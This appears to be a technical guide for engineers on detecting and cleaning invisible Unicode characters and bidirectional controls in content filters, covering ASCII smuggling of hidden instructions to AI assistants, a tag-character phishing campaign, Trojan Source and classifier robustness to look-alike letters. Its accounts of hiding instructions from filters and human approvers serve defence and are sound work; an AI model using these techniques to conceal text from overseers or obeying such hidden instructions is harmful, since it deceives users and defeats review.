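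Variation selectors are the largest family, with 256 numbered ones and a few more for Mongolian. Selector 16 after a heart makes it appear as a colour emoji, and selector 15 makes it appear as a plain symbol. In Chinese and Japanese, selectors distinguish variant shapes of one character. The Unicode Consortium keeps three lists of valid pairs, and in any other pair the selector has no effect on the display.

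The Unicode Consortium added tag characters so that plain text could carry a label for its language, then deprecated them because the scheme was complicated and unnecessary. It later restored them for emoji. Most flag emoji use a pair of special letters for a country code, but the standard list of country codes treats the United Kingdom as one entity, as Emojipedia's *Emoji Flags Approved For England, Scotland, Wales* explains. The flags of England, Scotland and Wales therefore each consist of a black flag, an invisible region code such as "gbwls" for Wales, and an invisible closing tag. Security articles often call the whole block largely deprecated, but only one of its 97 characters, U+E0001, still is. A team that deletes the block because it seems obsolete will break these flags.

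Unicode groups most invisible characters under a property called "default ignorable". Software that doesn't support one of these characters should draw nothing, rather than the empty box that usually marks a missing letter. The Unicode Consortium reasons that a box would only confuse the reader, since a joiner, for example, is invisible even in software that supports it. The property also covers some code points that have no character yet, so that older software can handle future additions. A filter should use this property instead of a handwritten list of zero-width characters, because such lists tend to omit the rarer families.

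The property doesn't cover every character that can look blank. It excludes ordinary spaces, control characters and private-use characters, whose meaning is set by private agreement. The Consortium wants software to show a visible placeholder for a private-use character it can't display, but these characters typically appear blank, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense in an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of attackers' methods. A filter needs a separate rule for them.

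### Why normalization leaves them in place

NFC and NFKC leave tag characters unchanged because Unicode defines no normalization mappings for them, as the trackr.live security blog post *Invisible Unicode Tags Smuggle Instructions Past Your LLM Filter* points out. The same is true of the zero-width space, the joiners and the soft hyphen. Unicode's stability guarantee also rules out adding such mappings later.

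Variation selectors survive normalization by design. Unicode contains 1,002 Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters that every normalization form replaces with a more common equivalent. Some users need to keep the distinction, so the Unicode Consortium defined a pair for each one, the common character followed by a selector, that normalization leaves unchanged. The combining grapheme joiner also blocks part of normalization. Placed between two accents, it stops a normalizer from sorting them into the usual order. Scholars of Hebrew texts sometimes need to prevent this sorting.

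NFKC turns the no-break space into an ordinary space, but a word split by one remains split. Unicode also defines NFKC_Casefold, which combines NFKC with case folding and also removes default ignorable characters. It suits a copy of the text used for matching words, but it erases too much to produce text for a model.

Removing invisible characters is therefore a separate step. It has to happen before the filter normalizes its copy of the text for the last time, in case one of them was separating a letter from its accent.

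### The phishing campaign behind the word "funding"

In September 2026 Microsoft described a large phishing campaign that its researchers came across while searching email for hidden instructions to AI assistants. Such instructions can be written in Unicode tag characters, which include an invisible counterpart for every printable ASCII character. Security researchers call this technique ASCII smuggling. According to Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters*, Riley Goodside showed in January 2024 that a language model could pick up instructions written this way, and Johann Rehberger followed with a tool for producing and decoding them.

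Microsoft's first detection rule matched any email with a code point from U+E0000 to U+E007F. It repeatedly caught harmless messages, all of which contained the flag emoji for England, Scotland or Wales. After the researchers excluded these emoji, most of the remaining matches came from email-security gateways, mailbox providers, and people forwarding or testing such messages for research. With so little background noise, a sudden rise in matches would be easy to see.

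It came on February 9, when hits rose about sixtyfold in a day:

| Date in 2026 | Messages that matched the rule |
|---|---|
| February 8 | About 21,000 |
| February 9 | More than 1.3 million |
| February 26 | 2.37 million, the highest daily total |
| Late March | About 80 percent fewer per weekday than in the first phase |
| After May 15 | A sharp drop, then low numbers with occasional small spikes |

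The figures from February 26 onward count only a group of finance-themed senders, which accounted for roughly 96 percent of the hits. These senders sent almost all their mail on weekdays, which Microsoft considers typical of scheduled bulk mailing.

The researchers read a sample of the messages and found emails offering business loans and credit lines. To evade filters, the senders had put a single invisible tag character inside words such as "funding". A person still saw "funding", but a rule looking for those seven letters in a row found no match. The sample contained no hidden instructions, which use the same characters to carry text that a model can read and a person can't.

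Microsoft's *Trend spotting email techniques* (2021) had already reported attackers breaking up keywords with invisible characters, and spammers have long used zero-width spaces and soft hyphens for this. The campaign's scale was new, as was its use of tag characters, which had become well known through research on AI. The campaign began before it used these characters, and Fortra, a security company, had documented it about a year before, according to ITPro's *Cyber criminals are adapting ASCII smuggling for mass phishing campaigns*. It continued after the senders stopped using them.

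The senders used hundreds of disposable domains, including 148 on February 9 alone, with names built from words like "capital" and "boost". They sent the mail through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate marketing service whose good reputation made the messages look more like ordinary advertising. ActiveCampaign told Microsoft that it had tested the technique on its own moderation system, which gave messages the same verdict with or without the invisible characters and treated heavy use of them as suspicious.

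Microsoft's email protection caught more than 99 percent of the messages with checks that didn't depend on detecting tag characters. These checks assess the reputation of senders and links, classify the content, and look for imitations of known brands. The system can also take a picture of a message and extract the visible words, so invisible characters don't matter. The Next Web's *An AI hacking trick is now being used* concluded that the campaign had failed.

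That is probably fair for customers of this one service, but if the same share held on the busiest day, the other layers could still have missed up to about 24,000 messages. Microsoft also didn't compare the emails with identical ones that lacked the tag characters, so nobody can tell whether adding them helped. Its researchers suggest that splitting a word might also confuse trained classifiers, because their tokenizers would cut it into unfamiliar pieces, but they report no measurements.

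The 99 percent figure is even less reassuring for anyone building a chat filter. Most of the layers that worked here use an email's sending server, domain and any links. A chat filter often has little more than the text, so if invisible characters defeat its text checks, it may have no other layer to catch the message.

### Four ways to deal with them

A pipeline can remove an invisible character, reject the message, flag it for attention, or replace the character with something visible.

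| Policy | Where it works well | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Remove | The filter's copy; text for the model, if the rule spares legitimate uses | Changes some emoji and some words |
| Reject | User names, tool names, product codes | Blocks ordinary messages if the rule is broad |
| Flag | Monitoring, and deciding what to examine more closely | Doesn't stop anything by itself |
| Show | Logs and reviewers' screens | Clutters text that a model has to read |

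Removing the invisible character makes "funding" match again, and Microsoft recommends doing this before any keyword check. Replacing the character with a space, as some tokenizers do, doesn't restore the match because it leaves "fun" and "ding" apart. The damage to legitimate text depends on how much the filter removes. Removing tag characters turns the flag of Wales into a plain black flag. AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* accepts this because it affects few flags and few important business operations. Removing every joiner does more damage because it breaks up family emoji and changes the spelling of Persian words.

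The removal code can also go wrong. Java stores each tag character as two halves, and AWS found that a commonly suggested clean-up function could delete one character and so join the halves of another. AWS's own version repeats the deletion until nothing changes, and also deletes stray halves. A test should therefore run the cleaner on its own output and confirm that the second run changes nothing. The test should also include rare but legitimate characters, because AWS's published Java sample shortens each code point to 16 bits before checking for stray halves, and so deletes some symbols for writing sign languages and some uncommon Chinese characters.

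Deletion is the wrong response to some other kinds of unusual data. Unicode has annotation characters that mark a note attached to a word. If a program deletes only these markers, the note becomes part of the sentence, and the Unicode Consortium warns that the result may even have the opposite meaning. The Consortium also recommends replacing noncharacters, which are code points that will never have a meaning in exchanged text, with a visible replacement character instead of deleting them. Sivonen (2018), in *Feedback related to taking security considerations into account in informative statements*, similarly argued that silently removing invalid byte sequences is more dangerous than reporting an error or inserting a visible marker. Removing a valid invisible character can also join the text on either side, so the filter must run its checks after the removal.

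Rejection is simple, and it suits fields where nobody has a good reason to use invisible characters. In a chat, it would block most messages containing a red heart emoji, because that emoji usually includes a variation selector. Users can't see the rejected character, so the error message has to give its position and, ideally, offer to remove it. Rejecting only tag characters outside flag emoji would affect very few people.

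Flagging worked well for Microsoft because tag characters are rare in normal email, so their presence is strong evidence of something odd. Joiners and variation selectors are weaker evidence because millions of people send them every day. trackr.live suggests recording the number and position of tag characters in the raw request, before any program has cleaned it, without storing the whole message. A log taken after cleaning would not show them.

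Displaying invisible characters helps human reviewers. The Unicode Standard describes a "Show Hidden" mode in which software draws a symbol for each one, and a review tool can print the code point instead. Making the characters visible is a poor way to prepare text for a model, however. Tag characters correspond to letters by a simple rule, so a capable model might read a hidden sentence just as well from the printed code points.

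### Telling misplaced characters from useful ones

All four policies work better if the software can distinguish invisible characters that serve their intended purpose from those that don't. Until recently, the Unicode Standard offered little guidance on this. Then other groups proposed using variation selectors to attach invisible data to plain text, and the Unicode Consortium's technical committee decided it had to clarify which uses were acceptable.

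Freytag, Davis and Scherer (2026), in *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant*, proposed a definition of a "misplaced" default ignorable character. It covers a tag character outside a valid flag sequence, a variation selector with no suitable character directly before it, and a Korean filler with no Korean letter beside it. It also covers any invisible character that is unassigned or deprecated, and almost any, other than a tag, that repeats the character before it. Under the proposal, software should draw the symbol for a missing glyph instead of interpreting or ignoring a misplaced character, so that the user knows something is there. The proposal cites attacks on AI systems as one of its reasons.

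The proposal was meant for Unicode 18.0. In May, *Unicode 18.0 Beta Review Opens for Feedback* (Constable, 2026) announced that the new version would revise the wording on variation sequences, and the Unicode Consortium's *BETA Unicode® 18.0.0* listed related changes to the section on security. The final standard appeared on September 16. Developers should take the exact rules from the published text, because the proposal left the final wording to the editors and its criteria were expected to be refined in later versions.

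A filter can apply these criteria to decide what to remove. The table compares this with removing every default ignorable character:

| Text | Remove all | Remove only misplaced ones |
|---|---|---|
| The flag of Wales | A plain black flag | Unchanged |
| A family emoji made with joiners | Several separate people | Unchanged |
| The Persian word for "bodies" | The word for "alone" | Unchanged |
| "funding" with a tag character inside | "funding" | "funding" |
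| "funding" with a zero-width space inside | "funding" | Unchanged, so still split |

The gentler rule suits the text that goes to the model, since it preserves what people meant to write. It misses the zero-width space in the last row because the criteria don't treat a single one as misplaced, even in a language that has no use for it. The stricter rule suits the copy that the filter compares with its word list, where a damaged emoji does no harm.

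It also helps to limit how many invisible characters can appear in a row. Outside emoji flags, ordinary text seldom has more than two, so a longer run deserves a closer look, whatever type of invisible character it contains. A team should check this threshold against its own traffic before acting on it. trackr.live warns that a rule for tag characters alone will miss text hidden with variation selectors, and AWS's published code covers only the tag block.

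### Cleaning what the model receives

When invisible characters split a word, removing them from the filter's copy is enough, because the filter then finds "funding" and can block the message. This approach fails when the invisible characters themselves spell out instructions. If an email contains a friendly greeting and an invisible sentence in tag characters, the filter deletes the tag characters from its copy, checks the greeting and finds nothing wrong. It then forwards the original, and the model receives a sentence the filter never checked. Removing the tag characters is worse than leaving them in, because the filter might otherwise have detected them.

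The team can close this gap by removing misplaced invisible characters from the main text right after the decoding step. The filter then makes its stricter copy from the cleaned text, which also goes to the model. If reviewers need to see what the sender tried, the team can keep the original in a restricted log.

Cleaning only what the user types leaves most of the risk in place, since users have little reason to hide instructions from themselves. AWS gives the example of an assistant that summarizes email. A stranger sends a message containing an invisible command to delete the inbox, and the owner then asks for a summary. The command is in the email the assistant fetched, so a filter on the owner's request doesn't check it. Web pages, search results, calendar entries, uploaded files and the output of other tools can also contain hidden text. Microsoft therefore recommends normalizing email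 before any AI system processes it.

According to NHIMG, an industry site about the identities of machines and AI agents, a team can easily make the mistake of cleaning the text for the chat window but not for the program that assembles the prompt. The text then looks fine on the screen, but the model still receives the hidden characters. File previews can mislead people in the same way.

The model's output also needs cleaning. A model that quotes a web page can copy the page's invisible characters into its reply. The user may then paste that reply into a document, or another program may pass it to a second model, which receives the hidden text from a source it has been told to trust. Any product that saves replies and retrieves them later can reintroduce the hidden text from its own records.

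Text can enter a prompt in so many places that a team will eventually miss one. The team can add a final check, just before tokenization, that stops the request if the finished prompt contains tag characters outside flag emoji. The check takes little compute and finds nothing if every earlier step works. If it does find something, the team's inventory of places where text enters is missing an entry.

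### Who should do the cleaning

Providers agree more on how to handle invisible characters than on who should do it. Customers of Bedrock, AWS's service for running language models, can strip tag characters in their own code before the model gets the text, or set up "denied topics" that block prompts and responses containing them. A denied topic can't remove the characters and let the rest of the message through. Because it is defined by a written description and sample phrases, it is also harder to predict than a check on code point numbers, and AWS advises customers to test for false positives. AWS's *Prompt injection security* makes customers responsible for preventing prompt injection, which it compares to SQL injection, where an attacker slips commands into a database query. Amazon secures the database, but customers have to write safe queries.

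In 2025 Viktor Markopoulos, a researcher at the security company FireTail, showed that invisible text could make Google's Gemini assistant recommend a malicious shopping site. Google declined to treat this as a security bug. According to BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*, it said the attack could "only result in social engineering" and that a fix would not make users less prone to such attacks. TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue* interpreted this as making users responsible.

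Google is right that invisible characters are only one way to hide text. Android Authority mentions instructions in the smallest available font, which no Unicode filter will catch. The existence of other methods is still a weak reason to leave tag characters available, because users can't be careful about something that doesn't appear on the screen, and removing the characters has almost no downside.

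Microsoft's email service detects invisible characters and can block messages that contain hidden instructions. This protection depends on the customer's licence and settings, and Microsoft tells other defenders to test how their own systems treat the characters. The proposed Unicode rule would make developers of software that displays text partly responsible for handling them, which would at least let people see that something is there.

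Given this disagreement, a team building on someone else's model has to assume that the provider doesn't strip invisible characters unless the provider says in writing that it does for the version in use. The team is also the only party that knows every document and tool its product reads from.

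## Handling text displayed in a different order from its storage

Twelve of Unicode's invisible characters change the display order of nearby text. Hebrew and Arabic text sometimes needs them because it runs from right to left but often contains numbers and English names that run the other way. A filter and a model both process the stored characters, so the reordering usually causes no mismatch between them, but a human reviewer sees the displayed order and may read something different.

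### Stored order and displayed order

Computers store text in what Unicode calls logical order, roughly the order in which somebody would type it or read it aloud. Software decides where each character goes only when it displays the text, using the Unicode Bidirectional Algorithm, which the Unicode Consortium (2026) publishes as Standard Annex 9. In its examples, capitals stand for Hebrew or Arabic letters, so the stored text "car means CAR" appears on the screen as "car means RAC".

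The algorithm gives each character a level. In an English paragraph, English letters have level 0 and Hebrew letters level 1. An English word inside a longer Hebrew passage can have level 2, if something marks the passage as a unit. The software then reverses stretches of text, starting with the highest level. For example, a Hebrew book title containing an English word might be stored as "AN INTRODUCTION TO java", where capitals stand for Hebrew letters. The first reversal turns only the English word around, giving "avaj". The second reverses the whole title, giving "java OT NOITCUDORTNI NA", with the English word the right way round again. The title now reads correctly for a Hebrew reader, who starts at the right.

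Letters have a fixed direction, but spaces and most punctuation take theirs from the surrounding text, so they can appear in the wrong place where two languages meet. Suppose an English sentence quotes somebody as saying "I NEED WATER!" in Hebrew. The exclamation mark is at the boundary between the two languages and takes the direction of the English sentence. The quotation therefore appears as "RETAW DEEN I!", and someone reading the Hebrew from right to left sees the exclamation mark first.

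### The characters that control direction

| Kind | Code points | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Marks | U+200E, U+200F, U+061C | Act like an invisible letter with a direction |
| Embeddings | U+202A, U+202B | Start a nested passage in one direction |
| Overrides | U+202D, U+202E | Force every following character into one direction |
| Isolates | U+2066 to U+2068 | Start a nested passage that can't affect the order of the text outside it |
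| Closing characters | U+202C, U+2069 | End an embedding or override (U+202C) or an isolate (U+2069) |

A right-to-left mark after the exclamation mark fixes the quotation, which then appears as "!RETAW DEEN I". The book title needs more, because it contains English inside Hebrew inside English. The Consortium shows what happens when a price follows the title:

| Title wrapped in | What appears on the screen |
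|---|---|
| An isolate | it is called "java OT NOITCUDORTNI NA" - $19.95 in hardcover. |
| An embedding | it is called "$19.95 - "java OT NOITCUDORTNI NA in hardcover. |

The embedding puts the price on the wrong side of the title. Unicode added isolates in version 6.3 to prevent this, and the Consortium encourages people to use them instead of embeddings in new documents. It also advises avoiding overrides wherever possible, for security reasons, though overrides have legitimate uses, such as part numbers that mix English letters, digits and Hebrew letters.

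Directional formatting characters have no effect beyond the end of the paragraph. The Unicode Consortium says that software should ignore them when comparing text and for every other purpose except display, so a filter should drop them, like other invisible characters, from the copy it checks against a word list. In text that people will read, deleting a closing character but leaving the opening one can change the display order of the rest of the paragraph.

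### One file, two programs

*Trojan Source*, published in November 2021 by the Cambridge researchers Boucher and Anderson, describes the best-known misuse of these characters. They showed that direction controls could make source code display as one program while the compiler processed another, and demonstrated this in twelve languages, including C, Java, JavaScript and Python. Many software projects rely on a person reading each change before accepting it, and that person could approve a program different from the one the compiler processes.

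Light Blue Touchpaper's *Trojan Source*, the blog post announcing the work, traces the idea to an earlier study in which the researchers used direction overrides and look-alike letters to mislead toxic content detectors.

To help look for earlier cases, GitHub searched more than a billion commits from 2021 for comments and strings that opened a direction control without closing it. It found 7,444, of which 98.8 percent were false positives. Some were faulty strings in right-to-left languages, and others had a stray control at the start of a file path. Boucher and Anderson suspect that most came from badly written developer tools. The remaining results included JavaScript that someone had deliberately made hard to read. Rust's developers searched the whole history of their language's package registry and found no sign of an attack.

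So nearly every alert from such a rule would be a false alarm, but fewer than one commit in 130,000 would trigger it, which is tolerable for a code repository. We can infer little from that rate about a chat service with many Arabic or Hebrew speakers, who have more reason to use these characters.

### How the software industry responded

Boucher and Anderson began contacting nineteen suppliers in July 2021 and gave them 99 days to prepare before publication. Nine committed to a fix. Some companies closed the report immediately because it didn't resemble a type of flaw they already knew. Reports that named a specific product at risk worked best. A team that reports a Unicode problem in somebody else's filter can expect similar responses.

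People also disagreed about who was responsible for the problem. The official vulnerability entry describes a flaw in the bidirectional algorithm, and Ubuntu's *CVE-2021-42574* (2021) lists its severity as 8.3, or "high". In a note on the same entry, reproduced in Debian's *CVE-2021-42574*, the Unicode Consortium attributes the problem to the nature of international text and adds that the algorithm already lets applications adjust how they display program text. Debian rates the urgency for its Rust package as "unimportant".

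| Software | Response |
|---|---|
| Rust compiler | Refuses by default to compile a file with these controls in comments or strings |
| GCC, a compiler for C and other languages | Warns by default about controls left open |
| LLVM, another compiler project | Added checks to a separate tool, to keep the compiler fast |
| Java | No change; its developers called it an issue for editors |
| GitHub | Shows a warning banner and the code points |
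| Bitbucket | Shows the code points |
| GitLab and Visual Studio Code | Show the controls and possible look-alike letters |
| Emacs | Highlights uses that look suspicious |

Vim, a text editor, needed no fix because it already displayed the code points.

Rust had the strictest response, even though the Rust Blog's *Security advisory for rustc (CVE-2021-42574)* (2021) says the compiler itself was not at fault. AlmaLinux's *[ALSA-2021:4590] Moderate* (2021) describes the change as two new checks, one for strings and one for comments. A developer who needs a directional control in a string can still write it as an escape code, which reviewers can see.

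The argument for Java's position is that a compiler's job is to compile, and that separate tools should check for suspicious code. Boucher and Anderson reply that compilers already warn about other well-known dangers, and that a check in the compiler protects far more people. A project can't choose its contributors' editors but does control its own build, so they suggest scanning for the control characters before each build and stopping if any are found. This works whatever the compiler does. Old compiler versions also remain in use, and Debian still lists the Rust compiler in its "bullseye" release as vulnerable.

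### Why the controls should close rather than disappear

The simplest defence is to ban direction controls from source code. This is fine for a project whose comments are all in English, but it penalizes programmers who write Hebrew comments that mention English function names, and escape codes can't replace the controls in a comment.

Boucher and Anderson prefer a narrower rule, which requires a direction control opened inside a comment or string to be closed there too. They repeat this rule in *Some Vulnerabilities are Invisible*. If a Hebrew comment opens an isolate and closes it, the code after the comment stays where it was, but an isolate left open can affect how the rest of the line is displayed. A comment that runs to the end of its line needs no closing character, because the line break ends the effect.

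A total ban also fails to make the display reliable, because ordinary Hebrew letters can reorder displayed code without any invisible characters. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of a variable with a Hebrew name. With the Hebrew again written in capitals, the stored line is "x + TAV == 1", which tests whether x plus the variable equals 1. A plain-text display shows "x + 1 == VAT", which looks like a different test. A left-to-right mark after the variable's name would correct the display, but the ban would forbid it.

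Even when the closing rule is followed, an embedding can change how the text around it is displayed, as it did with the price of the book. The rule also does not apply to directional marks, which have no closing character. Boucher and Anderson therefore slightly overstate its effect when they say it makes distorting the surrounding code impossible. The rule is a good minimum and raises few false alarms, but the display has to improve too.

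### Displaying code by its structure

The Unicode Consortium set up a group on source code in 2021. By December 2022 the group had a draft standard, and *Seeking comments on a newly proposed Unicode TS* (Honermann, 2022) asked C++ developers to comment on it. The resulting Technical Standard 55, *Unicode Source Code Handling* (2024), says that software should not prohibit direction controls but may warn when a control's effect crosses from one part of the code into another.

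Under the standard, editors should divide each line into "atoms", such as names, operators, numbers or the contents of comments. The editor places the atoms in a fixed order, normally left to right, and applies the bidirectional algorithm only inside each one. The expression with the Hebrew variable then appears as "x + VAT == 1". The variable's letters are in the right order for a Hebrew reader, and the test is intact. Microsoft's Visual Studio Code has worked largely this way since version 1.66.

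Code also appears outside editors, in terminals, emails and compiler error messages that display it as plain text. For these, the standard defines a conversion that removes unnecessary marks between atoms, inserts a left-to-right mark wherever Hebrew or Arabic would disturb the order, and closes any directional control left open in a comment before more code follows. If the conversion can't make a line display properly, it reports an error. A project can require every change to go through this conversion, so that the code displays correctly even in a review tool that doesn't parse it.

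A tool can correct the display order by inserting directional marks between atoms only if the programming language accepts them there. Ada ignores these marks, and Rust treats them as spaces.

### What the model reads and what a person approves

A tokenizer processes code points in stored order, as a compiler does, so the model never receives the displayed order unless somebody gives it a screenshot. The most important mismatch is therefore between the order the model receives and the order the person supervising it sees, for instance when that person has to approve a coding assistant's command or file change.

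*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) lists Trojan Source among the threats to coding agents, which are programs that let a model run commands and edit files. Rashidi (2026), in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, points out that this protocol, which is widely used to connect agents to tools, does not require the approval screen to match what the model receives. Rashidi tested tag characters, but the missing requirement matters just as much for direction controls.

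There is less direct evidence on display order. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) included reordered code in a test of how well GPT models understand programs, but that test does not measure how often developers approve a change that looks different from what will run.

Rashidi wants approval screens to be "byte-faithful", and *Unvalidated Trust* recommends showing the invisible characters in generated code as escape codes and asking the user to confirm. Both are sensible for a shell command, but a literal display of Arabic or Hebrew prose can introduce new errors. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of an Arabic sentence meaning "YouTube is a subsidiary of Google", which contains two direction controls. If an editor replaces these with visible labels and drops their effect, the sentence appears to mean that Google is a subsidiary of YouTube. Forcing every letter into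 left-to-right order can also mislead readers, because an Arabic string that reads "forbidden father" then looks like "welcome" with badly joined letters.

An approval screen can avoid this by displaying the text with the controls in effect and adding small labels to mark them. It can also ask for separate confirmation when commands or code contain an embedding, override or isolate. GitHub's figures suggest that developers would seldom need to confirm.

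The screen also needs protection, because software inserts file names, commands and links into its text. A Hebrew file name can accidentally change the display order of the words around it. The Unicode Consortium recommends wrapping inserted text in an isolate when its direction is unknown, and the HTML element bdi does this on web pages. Software should add the wrapper only to the displayed text and run the command exactly as the model wrote it.

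### When a filter should check both orders

For most messages the filter needs only the stored order, which is also what the model gets.

| Text | What the filter should check |
|---|---|
| No right-to-left letters and no direction controls | Stored order; the display is the same |
| Ordinary Arabic or Hebrew | Stored order |
| Text with an override, or with a control left open | Both orders |
| Model output with direction controls, for a person to read or approve | Both orders |
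| Text from a scan, screenshot or PDF | The extracted text, after confirming which order it is in |

Checking ordinary Hebrew in its displayed order is useless because the filter would compare its word list with reversed words. Override characters, however, can make the stored and displayed orders spell different things in any script. The service's operator can't be sure which version the model will act on, and a person will see the displayed one. Because overrides have few everyday uses, checking the displayed order as well adds little work.

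A PDF records where each letter goes on the page, so some programs that extract its text return Hebrew in displayed order. The filter then misses every Hebrew word on its list, and a model may also struggle with the text. The remedy is to fix the extraction step instead of adding reversed words to the list. An email filter that reads an image of the message also works from the displayed order, so its verdict may not apply to the stored text that an assistant later summarizes.

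One message can have several displayed orders. The bidirectional algorithm reorders each line after the paragraph is wrapped, so a narrow window may arrange a long passage differently from a wide one. The order also depends on the paragraph's base direction, which can come from its first letter or from an application setting. A filter can treat each paragraph as a single line, use the same base direction as the reviewer's screen, and look for words instead of long phrases, which wrapping is more likely to break up.

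A filter that needs to work out display order should use an existing library. The Unicode Consortium publishes reference programs in C and Java, along with test files, one of which covers every sequence of up to four direction types. Its online demonstration is less suitable for checking results because it still follows version 6.2 of the rules, which predates isolates.

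## Making a trained classifier robust to altered text

A word list misses an altered word because it compares characters exactly. A trained classifier often fails on odd spelling that a human reader could handle, even though it doesn't need an exact match and can use the rest of the sentence. Hackett and colleagues (2025) found that character changes could be used to evade six guardrail products and models. The problem starts in the classifier's tokenizer. A team can train the classifier on altered text, clean the text before it reaches the tokenizer, or have software read an image of the text instead.

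### How an altered word turns into fragments

Replacing one letter of "funding" with a Cyrillic lookalike leaves the word looking the same to a reader but changes the token IDs a classifier receives. If the classifier's vocabulary contains "funding" as a single token, most of what it learned about the word in training is tied to that token. The altered word no longer matches that token, so the tokenizer splits it into smaller pieces, perhaps a few Latin letters, one or two tokens for the Cyrillic letter, and then the rest. Those pieces also occur in many unrelated words, so they are weak evidence that the text is about money.

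*See the Text* (2025), a study of models that take in text as images, notes that even a minor typo can change the whole token sequence. Mady and colleagues measured the effect of look-alike letters on three common tokenizers. The altered text took 3.4 times as many tokens as the original with BERT's tokenizer, and about four times as many with RoBERTa's and DeBERTa's.

None of the three produced an "unknown" token, so an auditor who counts only those will find nothing wrong. A sudden rise in tokens per word is a better warning sign. The extra tokens also count toward the classifier's input limit. If altering the text quadruples its token count, a 200-token passage grows to 800 tokens and no longer fits into a classifier that accepts 512. A filter that cuts off the excess never checks the end of the passage.

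Some classifiers resist certain alterations without being designed to. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) tested many kinds of language software on altered text and found that invisible characters had no effect on their models for detecting toxic comments, emotions and names. They suggest that the tokenizers ignored these characters, or that the training data already contained some. A team can create either condition deliberately, and Mady and colleagues compared the two.

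### Cleaning the training text, the input, or both

Mady and colleagues trained a detector of machine-written text on 1.55 million English passages, half of them written by people. They varied whether they cleaned the training text and whether they cleaned the passages given to the finished detector, and tested every combination on 672,000 passages from RAID, a public benchmark whose organizers keep the test answers secret. RAID contains passages in their original form and in eleven altered versions, ranging from swapped characters to full paraphrases.

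The cleaner replaced look-alike letters using a hand-picked table and converted curly quotation marks and dashes to ASCII. It also removed accents and every invisible format character, and collapsed repeated spaces.

The table gives the percentage of machine-written passages the detector catches when its threshold is set so that it wrongly flags 1 percent of human writing.

| Training text | Input at inference | Unaltered | Look-alike letters | Zero-width spaces | All versions |
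|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned | As received | 95.28% | 11.05% | 1.12% | 79.48% |
| Cleaned | Cleaned | 95.44% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.52% |
| As collected | As received | 97.17% | 85.78% | 73.80% | 93.78% |
| As collected | Cleaned | 96.98% | 96.98% | 96.98% | 96.57% |

In the first row, the detector flags 1 percent of human writing and 1.12 percent of machine writing, so it can no longer tell them apart, though it still works well on unaltered text.

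The paper's abstract compares 11.05 and 1.12 percent, from the first row, with 96.98 percent, from the last. Those rows differ in both the training text and the input. The second row uses the same trained detector as the first but cleans the input, and this alone brings detection back to 95.4 percent. Nearly all of the improvement therefore comes from cleaning at inference.

### Why cleaning the training text did harm

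A classifier usually does best when its input resembles its training data, and the second row shows that cleaning both works. But the detector then depends entirely on the cleaner. If an update switches the cleaner off, or a document reaches the detector without passing through it, the results are those in the first row.

This happens because RAID stores altered versions of each passage, and three of its eleven alterations only swap or add characters. The cleaner turns those versions back into the original passage, so the training set contains several identical copies, and routine deduplication removes the extras. In a sample of 1,892 passages, only 1,223 distinct texts remained, a loss of 35.4 percent. The lost passages were the useful ones, because they gave the detector correctly labeled examples of broken-up words. Keeping the duplicates wouldn't have helped, since the cleaner had already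 removed their alterations.

The detector trained on text as collected, which included those examples, caught 85.78 percent of the machine-written passages with look-alike letters and 73.80 percent of those with zero-width spaces, even without cleaning at inference.

The two defences largely substitute for each other. Cleaning the input added 13.45 points to overall detection after training on cleaned text, but only 1.94 points after training on text as collected. These figures are averaged over both halves of the experiment, the second of which gave the detector an extra set of hand-made writing statistics that never helped. Cleaning also did little harm. With the best detector, it lowered detection by at most 0.24 points on the alterations it couldn't repair, and it barely changed the results on two outside collections with no altered characters.

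### How far to trust these figures

Each version of the detector was trained only once, and chance strongly affects the results of a training run. When Mady and colleagues trained one setup three times with different random starting points, detection at the 1 percent threshold varied by 10.68 points. A threshold this strict depends on a few human passages with unusually high scores, so a small shift in the scores can change the result a lot.

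This spread matters less for cleaning at inference, where each comparison uses the same trained detector with and without the cleaner, than for the choice of training text, where it matters a great deal because the comparison is between separate runs. With cleaned input, training on text as collected gave 96.57 percent overall against 94.52, a difference far smaller than the spread. It also scored higher in the half of the experiment with the extra statistics, by about seven points. Training on text as collected is probably the better choice, but the experiment proves its value only for uncleaned input, where the gap on altered passages is very large.

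The full recovery in the last row may not carry over to text outside RAID. Detection of altered and unaltered passages matches to two decimal places, so the look-alike table must cover practically every letter that RAID substitutes. RAID publishes most of its data, so anyone can see which letters those are, but a sender outside the benchmark can pick others.

All the data is in English, so it doesn't show the cleaner's worst side effects. The cleaner removes the combining marks and joiners that Hindi and Persian spelling need, and its table would put Latin letters into Russian words. Mady and colleagues say they don't know whether the method works for other scripts.

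The drop could also be smaller for a safety filter than for a detector of machine writing, because the detector judges style, while a filter for violent threats can often rely on several telling words, some of which may survive. However, the fragmentation is the same for both, and cleaning also helped Fast-DetectGPT, a detector that uses a language model's word probabilities instead of a trained classifier.

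### How much to clean

Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, tested cleaning on nine detectors of machine-written text. They altered the human passages as well as the machine-written ones, which most earlier tests had not done. They reasoned that human writing often passes through grammar checkers and formatting tools, and can pick up invisible characters without anyone trying to evade detection.

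Each detector was set to flag 1 percent of clean human documents. After zero-width characters were added, one detector flagged 98 percent of the human documents. On a second collection, two detectors flagged every human document. So fragmentation can hide bad text, and it can also make a classifier flag innocent text, depending on what the classifier associates with odd tokens.

When Shill and Nandi ran Fast-DetectGPT with the larger language models that its developers recommend, it did better on clean text but flagged 99.9 percent of the altered human documents, up from 2 percent with the weaker version.

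Shill and Nandi fixed this by removing zero-width characters, replacing look-alike characters using a table of 47 pairs, applying NFKC and collapsing repeated spaces. After this cleaning, 97 percent of the documents with zero-width characters matched their originals byte for byte, and the worst detector's false-positive rate fell from 98.5 percent to 1 percent.

They also tried Unicode's full look-alike table in place of their own, and the larger table did worse:

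| | Table of 47 pairs | Unicode's full table |
|---|---|---|
| Substituted characters removed | 61.8% | 98.0% |
| Detection of machine text with look-alikes | 86 to 104% of its normal level | Not restored |
| Detectors with more false positives on clean human text | None of nine | Four of nine |

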